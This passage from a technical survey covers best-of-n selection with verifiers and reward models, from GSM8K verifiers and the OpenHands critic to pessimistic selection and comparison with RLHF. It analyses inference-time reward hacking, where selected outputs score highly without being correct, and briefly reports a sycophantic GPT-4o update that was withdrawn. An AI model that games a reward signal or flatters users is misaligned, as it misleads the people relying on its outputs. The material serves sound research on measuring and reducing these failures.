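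Generating one output at a time can also be slow. If each takes five seconds, ten attempts take 50 seconds, while a server with spare capacity could produce all ten in little more than five. Jacobson and colleagues propose a compromise with at most two batches. After the first batch, the system calculates how much a second batch of N outputs would improve the best percentile so far, u:

expected improvement = N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1)

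Generating ten more outputs would raise the best one by 3.8 percentile points on average if it is at the 90th percentile, but by only 0.05 points if it is at the 99th. The system generates a second batch only if the expected improvement is worth the cost and the wait, and it predicts the wait from how long the first batch took.

In simulations with 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompts, the method matched the average percentile of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer outputs. Knowing each output's exact percentile would have raised the saving to 25.0%, and also being able to stop after any output would have raised it to 48.75%. When waiting time was counted along with outputs, the results depended heavily on the server. If waiting time grew in proportion to batch size and was given a large weight, the method reduced the combined total by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version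 that ignored how long the first batch took. If batch size didn't affect waiting time, both versions saved almost nothing. The waiting times came from a formula, so the method still needs to be tested on a real server.

### The first verifiers for school mathematics

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues showed that best-of-n with a correctness classifier was practical. They created GSM8K, a dataset of problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and kept 1,000 of them for testing. They used versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

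The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written solutions, stopping after two passes through the data to keep its outputs varied. This model generated 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all. A program labelled each solution by checking only its final answer, so some solutions with faulty reasoning counted as correct. The researchers then trained a second copy of the model, the verifier, to predict these labels. They used a squared-error loss and reported that using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference.

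The verifier estimated the probability of a correct answer after every token of the solution. This was a harder task and training was slower at first, but the verifier eventually did better than one that gave a single score at the end, which soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that scoring every token encouraged the verifier to assess the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. Continuing to train it to predict the text of solutions also helped.

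For each test problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model and its verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model giving a single answer, which is about the same gain as making the model 30 times larger. With small training sets, the verifier did not help.

Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on fairly crude clues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

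With the smaller model, accuracy rose as the number of solutions generated per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. The researchers suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They chose 100 solutions per problem because that captured most of the benefit with a moderate amount of compute. Selecting the most common answer among the highest-scoring solutions improved accuracy further. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

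### The OpenHands critic

Cobbe and colleagues could compare every answer with a reference. Real programming work seldom provides such a clear result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a classifier on sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. The classifier, which they call a critic, reads the record of a finished attempt and scores it. (The critic in Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Steer, Don't Solve*, by contrast, gives an agent advice while it works.)

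The researchers divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it had finished. One of their two signs of success was whether the project had merged, or accepted, the pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that the segment contributed to. This gave labels for 9,750 segments, or 6%, but all segments that contributed to the same pull request got the same label, even if later work had replaced their code.

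The second sign was code survival, the share of a segment's code that remained in the final merged version:

code survival = (lines still present in the merged version) / (lines the segment added or changed)

If the agent wrote 50 lines and 30 remained, code survival is 0.6. The researchers labelled a segment only when they could clearly trace a saved change to it, so just 5,349 segments, or 4%, had this label. Survival can differ from correctness, because a developer may rewrite working code to suit the project's style or merge code with an unnoticed bug.

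To learn from the other segments, Wang and colleagues defined 24 behavioural features and had OpenAI's o3 model label them. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action at least three times. Nine describe the user's next message, including its overall sentiment and whether it corrects the agent or asks it to undo something. The other two record technical failures, such as a network outage. They gave o3 the segment and the user's next message, but not the merge or survival result.

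The critic is a version of the language model Qwen3-4B that predicts both the features and success. In outline, its training minimises

loss = Σ (feature loss, all segments) + Σ (success loss, segments with an outcome label)

The unlabelled segments teach the critic to recognise problems such as skipped tests, and it can use the same internal representation to predict success. The user's next message only supplies training labels, so the critic can score a new attempt without it. The researchers also added 4,238 attempts from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks with tests.

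The features predicted failure much better on benchmarks than in real use. On SWE-bench, attempts that o3 marked as incomplete were 21 percentage points less likely to pass the tests than other attempts. In the real sessions, the same feature made no significant difference, and segments where the agent kept repeating a failed action were six points more likely to succeed. A request to undo the work was the clearest warning sign, and segments with one had a success rate 13 points lower.

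### How the critics compared

Wang and colleagues tested selection on SWE-bench Verified, using four attempts per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. They compared the critics on the 148 of 500 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed. On these tasks, an attempt chosen at random from the eight passed 57.9% of the time.

They tried three ways of learning from code survival. Two used cross-entropy, one with a label of 1 only if all the code survived and the other with a label of 1 if at least half did. The third used squared error on the share of code that survived. The AUROC column shows how well each critic predicted its own type of outcome in held-out real sessions.

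| Training | AUROC on real outcomes | Chosen attempt right, n = 8 | Average attempts with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark records only | 0.45–0.48 | 45.6% | 5.12 |
| Merge labels, no features | 0.64 | 57.1% | 4.13 |
| Merge labels and features | 0.58 | 72.1% | 1.44 |
| Survival (all code), no features | 0.65 | 63.6% | 1.76 |
| Survival (all code) and features | 0.69 | 73.8% | 1.35 |
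| Survival (at least half) and features | 0.54 | 72.1% | 1.48 |
| Survival (squared error) and features | 0.51 | 45.6% | 4.80 |

Adding the features made the largest difference. It raised the accuracy of the chosen attempt by about 10 points with survival labels and 15 with merge labels, but lowered the AUROC for merge labels from 0.64 to 0.58. Overall AUROC again poorly predicted which critic would choose well among attempts at the same task. Even the critic with the best AUROC, 0.69, is far from reliable for judging real work.

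The critic trained with squared error did no better than the one trained on benchmark records alone, and worse than choosing at random. The comparison doesn't show that squared error caused the failure, because the target changed along with the loss, and the squared-error critic also had to predict fractions. Cobbe and colleagues found that the loss hardly mattered, but their labels were all 1 or 0, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The critic that OpenHands released uses cross-entropy.

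The critic trained only on benchmark records may be weaker partly because it had far less data, with 4,238 attempts instead of more than 150,000 segments. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the difference in performance to the nature of real sessions, where goals change along the way and success often depends on whether the work survives review.

For early stopping, the system went through the attempts in random order and accepted the first one that scored above 0.5. With the critic that was best at choosing among eight attempts, this took 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than running all eight, and improved on random choice by 17.7 points. Users of the OpenHands command-line tool can apply the same rule with their own threshold. Scoring takes about a second, while o3 takes 17 seconds to label the features.

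Some of the improvement from early stopping may come from how the researchers set up the test. The critic trained on benchmark records also gained 12.9 points from early stopping, even though it chose worse than chance among all eight attempts.

The gains are also smaller when averaged over the whole benchmark. An improvement of 15.9 points on 148 tasks is about 24 more solved tasks, or 4.7 points over all 500. In a separate comparison in the paper that appears to cover every task, the critic scores 77.8% and random choice scores 73.2%. With only 148 tasks, the critic's 73.8% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points. The benchmark's flawed tests add uncertainty.

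The results for each language model separately are much weaker. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing at random.

| Critic | Four attempts by Sonnet 4.5 | Four attempts by Opus 4.5 | Eight attempts, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival (all code), no features | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival (all code) and features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

Without the features, the critic improved results on Sonnet's attempts but worsened them on Opus's. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned clues specific to one model, and that the features made its judgement more general.

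With only four attempts drawn from the combined set, the critic with features already gained 14.8 points, so the larger gain with both models isn't mainly due to having more attempts. The gain is probably larger because the combined set includes tasks that one model usually solves and the other usually fails. A critic can do well on those tasks by recognising the stronger model's way of working, even if it can't tell that model's good attempts from its bad ones. Anyone who mixes models should therefore compare the critic with a rule that always takes the stronger model's attempt.

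## Why more candidates can make the choice worse

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it also produces more wrong ones, any of which might get the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall once they generated more than 400 solutions per problem. Even when accuracy doesn't fall, it can level off well below what a perfect scorer would achieve.

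### The accuracy ceiling

Consider a checker that only accepts or rejects, such as a set of unit tests. Suppose a share p of a model's outputs to a query is right, and the checker accepts right outputs at rate T and wrong ones at rate F. The system generates n outputs and returns one of the accepted ones at random. A share pT of all outputs is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)F is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are right is therefore

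ceiling = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If T is greater than F, accuracy can't exceed this ceiling however large n is, because more sampling adds right and wrong outputs to the accepted set in the same proportions. The table uses T = 0.9 and F = 0.2.

| n | Accuracy if p = 40% | Accuracy if p = 5% | Perfect checker, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 13% | 19% |
| 16 | 75% | 19% | 56% |
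| 64 | 75% | 19% | 96% |

If the checker rejects every output, the system in this table returns one anyway, as do the batch procedures that Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts an empty result as a failure. Using that rule here would lower the first figure from 40% to 36% but leave the ceiling unchanged.

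On hard queries, false acceptances matter much more than false rejections. When p is 5%, accepting every correct output would raise the ceiling only from 19% to 21%, while reducing F from 0.2 to 0.01 would raise it to 83%.

### Answers that take many attempts

Now suppose that half the queries have a p of 40% and half have a p of 5%, and the system returns the first output that the checker accepts. Of the outputs accepted on the first attempt, 43% are wrong, compared with 64% of those accepted on the fifth. The checker is the same, but after four attempts only 7% of the easy queries still have no accepted answer, compared with 34% of the hard ones.

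Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. With each model, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They used the original unit tests as the checker and much larger test suites to determine which programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted every number to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only integers.

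Among programs that passed the tests, a larger share were wrong when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues then scored a correct program as a gain of 1, no program as 0 and a wrong program as a loss. When that loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even if computation was free.

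If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer carries a penalty of c, an accepted answer is worth returning only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. On the easier query, an answer accepted by the checker in the table has at most a 75% chance of being right, so returning it would lose at least 0.25 on average, and the best number of attempts is zero. The models in the study are old, but the same calculation applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

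Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite pattern. Across 17 models, stronger models' wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests more often, with rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because they use different denominators. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

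Mathematics shows a similar pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each problem and used a program to compare the final answers with the reference answers. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from.

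| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between the first two rows could be chance, but the difference between the first and last is too large for that. Many of the faulty solutions probably reached the correct final answer by luck, despite broken reasoning. An owner who cares only about the final answer would still count those as right, but someone using them to train a model, as Rao and colleagues were, should not.

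### Asking the judge again

Asking an unreliable judge several times and taking a majority vote works if its errors are independent. But if a persuasive mistake fools the judge most of the time, voting makes that mistake more likely to be accepted.

Suppose 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted on each call, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. With many calls, a majority vote accepts nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second, so the share of wrong answers accepted rises to 60%. If the judge always accepts the same 90% of right answers, the ceiling at p = 40% falls from 56% to 50%.

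Iyengar proves the general condition. Write T₁ and F₁ for the acceptance rates with one call and Tₖ and Fₖ for the rates with a majority of k calls. Extra calls lower the ceiling exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Voting hurts if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. To test this, Iyengar used existing verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and treated each call as a verdict from a randomly chosen judge.

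| Change from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks whose ceiling fell | 61% | 14% or fewer |
| Accuracy with 64 candidates | almost unchanged | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, so the extra calls did not help. On GPQA the extra calls helped, and they helped more as the number of candidates grew. An owner can tell which case applies by collecting repeated verdicts on a few hundred labelled outputs and comparing the two ratios.

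### Why the highest scores decide the result

As n grows, best-of-n with numerical scores picks its output from a smaller and higher part of the score range. At large n, accuracy depends only on the fraction of the highest-scoring outputs that are correct.

Suppose a classifier gives one of three scores to the outputs for a query, and the system breaks ties at random.

| Score | Share of outputs | Share of these that are right |
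|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 39% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 60% | 10% |

This classifier would pass the usual tests. Its AUROC within the query is 0.85, and its calibration error is below 0.01 because few candidates get the misleading top score. But choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates makes that score common among the selected outputs.

| n | Average score of the chosen output | Accuracy of the chosen output |
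|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 69% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 74% |
| 16 | 0.83 | 71% |
| 64 | 0.89 | 52% |
| 256 | 0.98 | 25% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 8 and then falls towards 20%, while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the selected outputs increasingly score highly for reasons other than being right. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

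Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the process as a contest between the best-scoring right output and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly

μ + σ√(2 log m)

The mean matters most when m is small. As m grows, the second term takes over and the group with the wider spread wins. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when right outputs have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, but wrong outputs have the wider spread, σ_w > σ_c. Setting the two maxima equal, and ignoring the difference in group sizes, gives the approximate turning point:

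n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

If the means differ by 2, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 1 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.5. Because n* is so sensitive to this difference, it is risky to guess a safe n from experience with another model.

The AUROC within a query determines only the early trend. Going from one candidate to two helps whenever this AUROC is above 0.5, but the result with many candidates depends on the extreme scores.

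Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy kept rising in some settings but levelled off or fell in others. Iyengar found a similar contrast between two benchmarks when selecting answers by a score that combined many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, less than with a single judge call.

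### Coverage

Whether a larger n is worth the risk depends on coverage, a word that researchers use in two ways. For Iyengar, coverage is the probability that at least one of n outputs is right. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead measure how far the model's ordinary outputs are from the ideal ones:

C = average of π*(y | x) / π(y | x), over outputs y drawn from π*

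Here π is the language model, π* is the ideal distribution of outputs, and a larger C means poorer coverage. If π is right with probability p, and π* is π with its wrong outputs removed, then each right output is 1/p times as likely under π* as under π, so C = 1/p. For example, a model that is right 5% of the time has a C of 20.

The system needs an n of several times C to be fairly sure of generating a correct output. But best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely as it is in a single sample, including outputs that the reward model badly overrates. If the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary outputs is ε², its mean squared error on the chosen outputs can be as high as nε². A typical error of 0.02 could grow to 0.1 at n = 25 and to 0.4 at n = 400. These are worst cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n's losses can grow this way. They also prove that no selection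 method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times √(Cε²).

### Choosing n on held-out data

The simplest remedy is to test different values of n before deployment and use the one that gives the highest accuracy, provided that the test queries resemble future ones.

Iyengar automates the choice with a planner called SPLIT. It uses a pilot sample, typically 32 labelled outputs per task, to estimate how difficulty varies and how often the checker errs. It then predicts accuracy for each combination of models, number of outputs and number of checks, and picks the best one within a budget. On new tasks, suitable versions of SPLIT came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one case.

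SPLIT's predictions were much less accurate than its choices. On one programming benchmark, its largest prediction error averaged between 3 and 8.5 points, depending on the budget, but its choices lost only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Most of the error affected all the options alike, so it didn't change their order.

How strict the threshold should be also depends on n. In a test on SWE-bench Verified, rejecting every program that scored below 0.5 reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% with only one attempt, because the checker rejected some correct programs and there was nothing to replace them. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better.

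Yano and colleagues offer a method that needs no labels. As scores come in for a query, it fits two bell curves to them and assumes that the higher-scoring curve represents right outputs. It stops generating candidates if the lower-scoring curve is wider and the estimated n* has passed. For a reward model that was particularly prone to reward hacking, this improved accuracy on the datasets where best-of-n degraded, and saved computation, but it didn't improve accuracy where more candidates were still helping. The assumption is weakest on queries with no right outputs, where the danger is also greatest, because the higher-scoring curve would represent only the more persuasive mistakes.

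### Pessimism by rejection sampling

Best-of-n has only one setting, so using more computation also means trusting the reward model more. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It gives each output y with score r(y) a weight

w(y) = max( (r(y) − h) / β, 0 )

where β sets the degree of caution and h is a cut-off. The method has four steps:

1. Generate N outputs and score them.
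2. Find the cut-off h that makes the average weight equal to 1.
3. Go through the outputs one by one, accepting each with probability w(y) divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted output, or one extra output if none is accepted.

For example, four outputs might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, with a maximum possible score of 1 and a β of 0.2. The cut-off is then 0.45, which gives weights of 2.25, 1.75, 0 and 0. The largest possible weight is 0.55 / 0.2 = 2.75, so the acceptance probabilities are 82%, 64%, 0% and 0%. The method discards the two poor outputs but accepts the 0.9 output only somewhat more often than the 0.8 one. No output can become more than about 2.75 times as likely as it was before selection, however many the system generates, whereas the limit in best-of-n is n.

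With the right β, the guaranteed loss matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant and doesn't grow with N. The proof assumes that scores have a known maximum and that the reward model's average error on ordinary outputs is small. The right β depends on that error and on C, both unknown in practice, so the owner needs labelled data to tune β.

The experiments used up to 8,192 outputs per question. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, the small reward model OASST gave the chosen outputs higher scores as the number of outputs grew, while their accuracy fell. With the language model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n ended 5.6% below the accuracy of an ordinary output, while pessimism ended 0.9% above it. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained slightly more than pessimism (13.1% versus 12.4%).

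Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the labels were simply right or wrong. Their theory predicts that, with such labels, best-of-n is already close to optimal if n is chosen well. Anyone with a correctness classifier should therefore try tuning n before adopting the more complicated method.

### Soft selection and hedging

Soft best-of-n also reduces reliance on the top score. It generates n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(b · score). When b = 0, all outputs are equally likely, and as b grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the three coat answers, with scores of 0.81, 0.22 and 0.05, the method picks $50 about 93% of the time when b = 5.

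In the three-score example, soft selection from 64 outputs with b = 10 would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 52% for best-of-64, because the 25 or so outputs that score 0.80 together outweigh the one or two that score 0.99. But best-of-8 does just as well with an eighth of the outputs. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that softening helps most when the reward model is poor, though the analysis assumes bounded scores and a limited average error. With a reliable reward model, soft selection sometimes discards the best output for no benefit.

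Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n with a single setting, μ. For each query, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. Because μ doesn't have to be a whole number, the owner can adjust the strength of selection smoothly. If scores are percentiles, the method comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a higher score and a smaller KL divergence from the original model. It doesn't prevent reward hacking unless μ is well chosen.

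Their tuning method, HedgeTune, chooses μ, b or n from labelled examples. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Collect outputs with both a reward-model score and a true label.
2. Convert each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1.
3. Estimate q(u), the share of outputs at percentile u that are right.
4. Compute the accuracy of best-of-n as the average of q(u) with weights n·uⁿ⁻¹, and find the n at which it stops rising.

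The last step uses a theorem that accuracy has at most one turning point as n grows, which is too general as stated. If q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.8u¹⁰⁰, accuracy rises to 54% at n = 3, falls to 40% at n = 35 and rises again to 74% at n = 1,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n when q(u) changes direction at most once, for example when accuracy rises with the score and drops only near the top. Plotting accuracy over the whole range of n would reveal the exceptions.

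Khalaf and colleagues tested the selection methods on 800 chat prompts with 12,600 responses each, using small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one. Where quality rose and then fell, well-chosen settings gave results at or near the peak. The larger reward model also supplied the "true" scores, so the test doesn't show how well hedging works for factual correctness. HedgeTune needs true labels for calibration, so its main advantage over trying several values of n is that it finds the setting efficiently.

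### Signs to monitor

The clearest warning sign is a rise in the scores of chosen outputs without a matching rise in their accuracy. Detecting it requires checking a random sample of the outputs the system returned. Testing calibration on all generated outputs isn't enough, as the three-score example shows. Accuracy can also change because the questions have become easier or harder, so it helps to generate and return a single output, without selection, for a small share of queries and check those too.

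An audit is also warranted if the chosen outputs get longer as n increases. The direct evidence is limited. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed the tests broke style rules, including limits on length, more often than correct programs did. But the classifier in *CharacterFlywheel* learned to favour wordy replies, and selection would amplify such a bias. A fair comparison uses chosen and discarded outputs for the same query, because harder questions may need longer answers. If the chosen outputs are consistently longer but no more accurate, the classifier is probably rewarding length.

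An owner who upgrades the language model should measure the classifier again, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Iyengar compared wrong answers to MATH-500 from two sizes of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When the threshold was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. After an upgrade, the owner should therefore label a new sample of outputs, reset the threshold and choose n again. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so if a stronger model's mistakes start to pass, the owner has to write better tests.

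## How selection compares with reinforcement learning from human feedback

Best-of-n and RLHF both push outputs towards high scores from a reward model, so both can favour outputs that the reward model scores too highly. RLHF changes the language model's weights, whereas selection changes only which instruction, model or output the system uses.

| | Selection with a correctness classifier | RLHF |
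|---|---|---|
| Usual labels | Right or wrong, from programs, judges or users | People's preferences between outputs |
| Usual loss for the reward model | Cross-entropy | Bradley-Terry |
| What changes | A choice | The model's weights |
| When most of the computing cost falls | At every query | Once, before release |
| How to undo it | Switch off the selector | Restore the old weights |
| Access needed | The model's outputs | The model's weights |

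The first two rows describe common practice, not requirements, because what data to train a reward model on and how to use its scores are separate decisions. A reward model can rank candidates or supply the reward for training, whether it learned from logs or from paid preference labels. Peng and colleagues, for example, trained WildReward on chat logs and then used it to improve a language model.

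Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis from its users, and OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings to the reward for its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it had to withdraw. A selector that favours flattery does similar harm while it runs, but it does not change the language model and can be switched off. Training can also change behaviour unintentionally. Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that preference training raised human ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

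Selection works with a model available only through an interface, and it can choose among models from several companies. Someone without access to a model's weights may still be able to do some training, since standard fine-tuning services accept example prompts and replies.

### The RLHF objective and its solution

RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

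The average is over outputs y from π. π_ref is the original model, r is the reward model's score, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

Lambert derives the solution in a few steps. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over outputs from π, so the objective is the average of

r − β log(π / π_ref) = −β log[ π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ]

The terms π_ref · exp(r/β) don't sum to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives the distribution

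π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The ideal RLHF model is therefore the original model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

Suppose the original model answers the coat question with $48 half the time, $50 40% of the time and $32 10% of the time.

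| Answer | Score | Original probability | Solution with β = 1 | Solution with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 0.22 | 50% | 38% | 6% |
| $50 | 0.81 | 40% | 55% | 93% |
| $32 | 0.05 | 10% | 6% | 1% |

A smaller β gives the scores more influence. An answer that the original model never gives would still have zero probability whatever its score, so this ideal solution, like best-of-n, can't add new answers. Real training only approximates this solution, because one set of weights has to handle every query and the algorithm learns from a limited number of samples.

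### Why best-of-n comes close

Best-of-n also reweights the original distribution. If no scores tie, an output at percentile u becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, which we can write as

n · exp((n − 1) log u)

This distribution has the same form as the RLHF solution, with (n − 1) log u in place of r/β. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that in a simple one-step setting, the two distributions are identical only when the reward is a constant plus a multiple of log u.

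Best-of-n and the RLHF solution differ with other rewards, but often very little. If the reward is the percentile itself, best-of-4 beats an ordinary output 80.0% of the time, and the RLHF solution with the same KL divergence does so 80.4% of the time. For best-of-16, both figures round to 94.1%. Since no method can do better than the RLHF solution at a given divergence, best-of-n has almost no room for improvement on this measure.

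In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for very long outputs when n is about e raised to the KL divergence. They assume, unrealistically, that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to models whose next token depends on recent ones.

The exponential relation between n and KL divergence is also the main limit on best-of-n. Reaching a divergence of 2 takes about 19 outputs per query, while reaching 10 takes about 60,000. A trained model can diverge that far and still generate only one output per query.

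### Gold and proxy reward models

These results concern the reward model's own score, which may not reflect quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as each method optimizes the score further. Having people judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and used most of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n and PPO to versions of GPT-3, using the proxies' scores, and measured the results with the gold model.

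With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell as the methods pushed the proxy's score higher. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the curve's form using values of n up to 1,000, and that form then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

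Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

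Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty, because they train on rewards that are harder to exploit and want the model to explore further.

Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n with the standard formula. Beirami and colleagues later showed that this formula gives only an upper bound, though a close one for long replies.

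The 2022 study found no simple rule for how results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

highest achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Under this rule, a K much larger than log M adds risk but no benefit. The gain also grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

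They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with about half for a gain proportional to M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. The results were similar for best-of-n and for the ideal RLHF solution, which the researchers approximated by reweighting 8,192 stored outputs per prompt. They didn't train a language model with reinforcement learning, so the rule remains untested where real training departs from the ideal.

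### Training a model to imitate its best outputs

Developers can avoid generating n outputs for every query by training the model to write what best-of-n would have chosen. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as widely used but poorly documented. Developers run best-of-n on 10 to 30 or more outputs per training prompt, then fine-tune the model on the chosen outputs as they would on human-written examples.

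Meta trained its Llama 2 models partly in this way. Some developers instead keep the highest-scoring outputs across all prompts, which favours prompts whose outputs tend to score highly. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four outputs each, the top five outputs include two for one prompt and none for another. Comparing outputs across prompts is particularly risky with a Bradley-Terry reward model, because its scores aren't comparable between prompts.

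Lambert also recommends training a second model on randomly chosen outputs from the same set. If the second model does as well as the first, the reward model contributed nothing.

Other methods try to reproduce the whole best-of-n distribution. For n = 4, an output at the 90th percentile of reward should become 2.9 times as likely, and one at the median half as likely. Beirami and colleagues note that the formula for these ratios still makes sense when n isn't a whole number, and several of these methods use such values.

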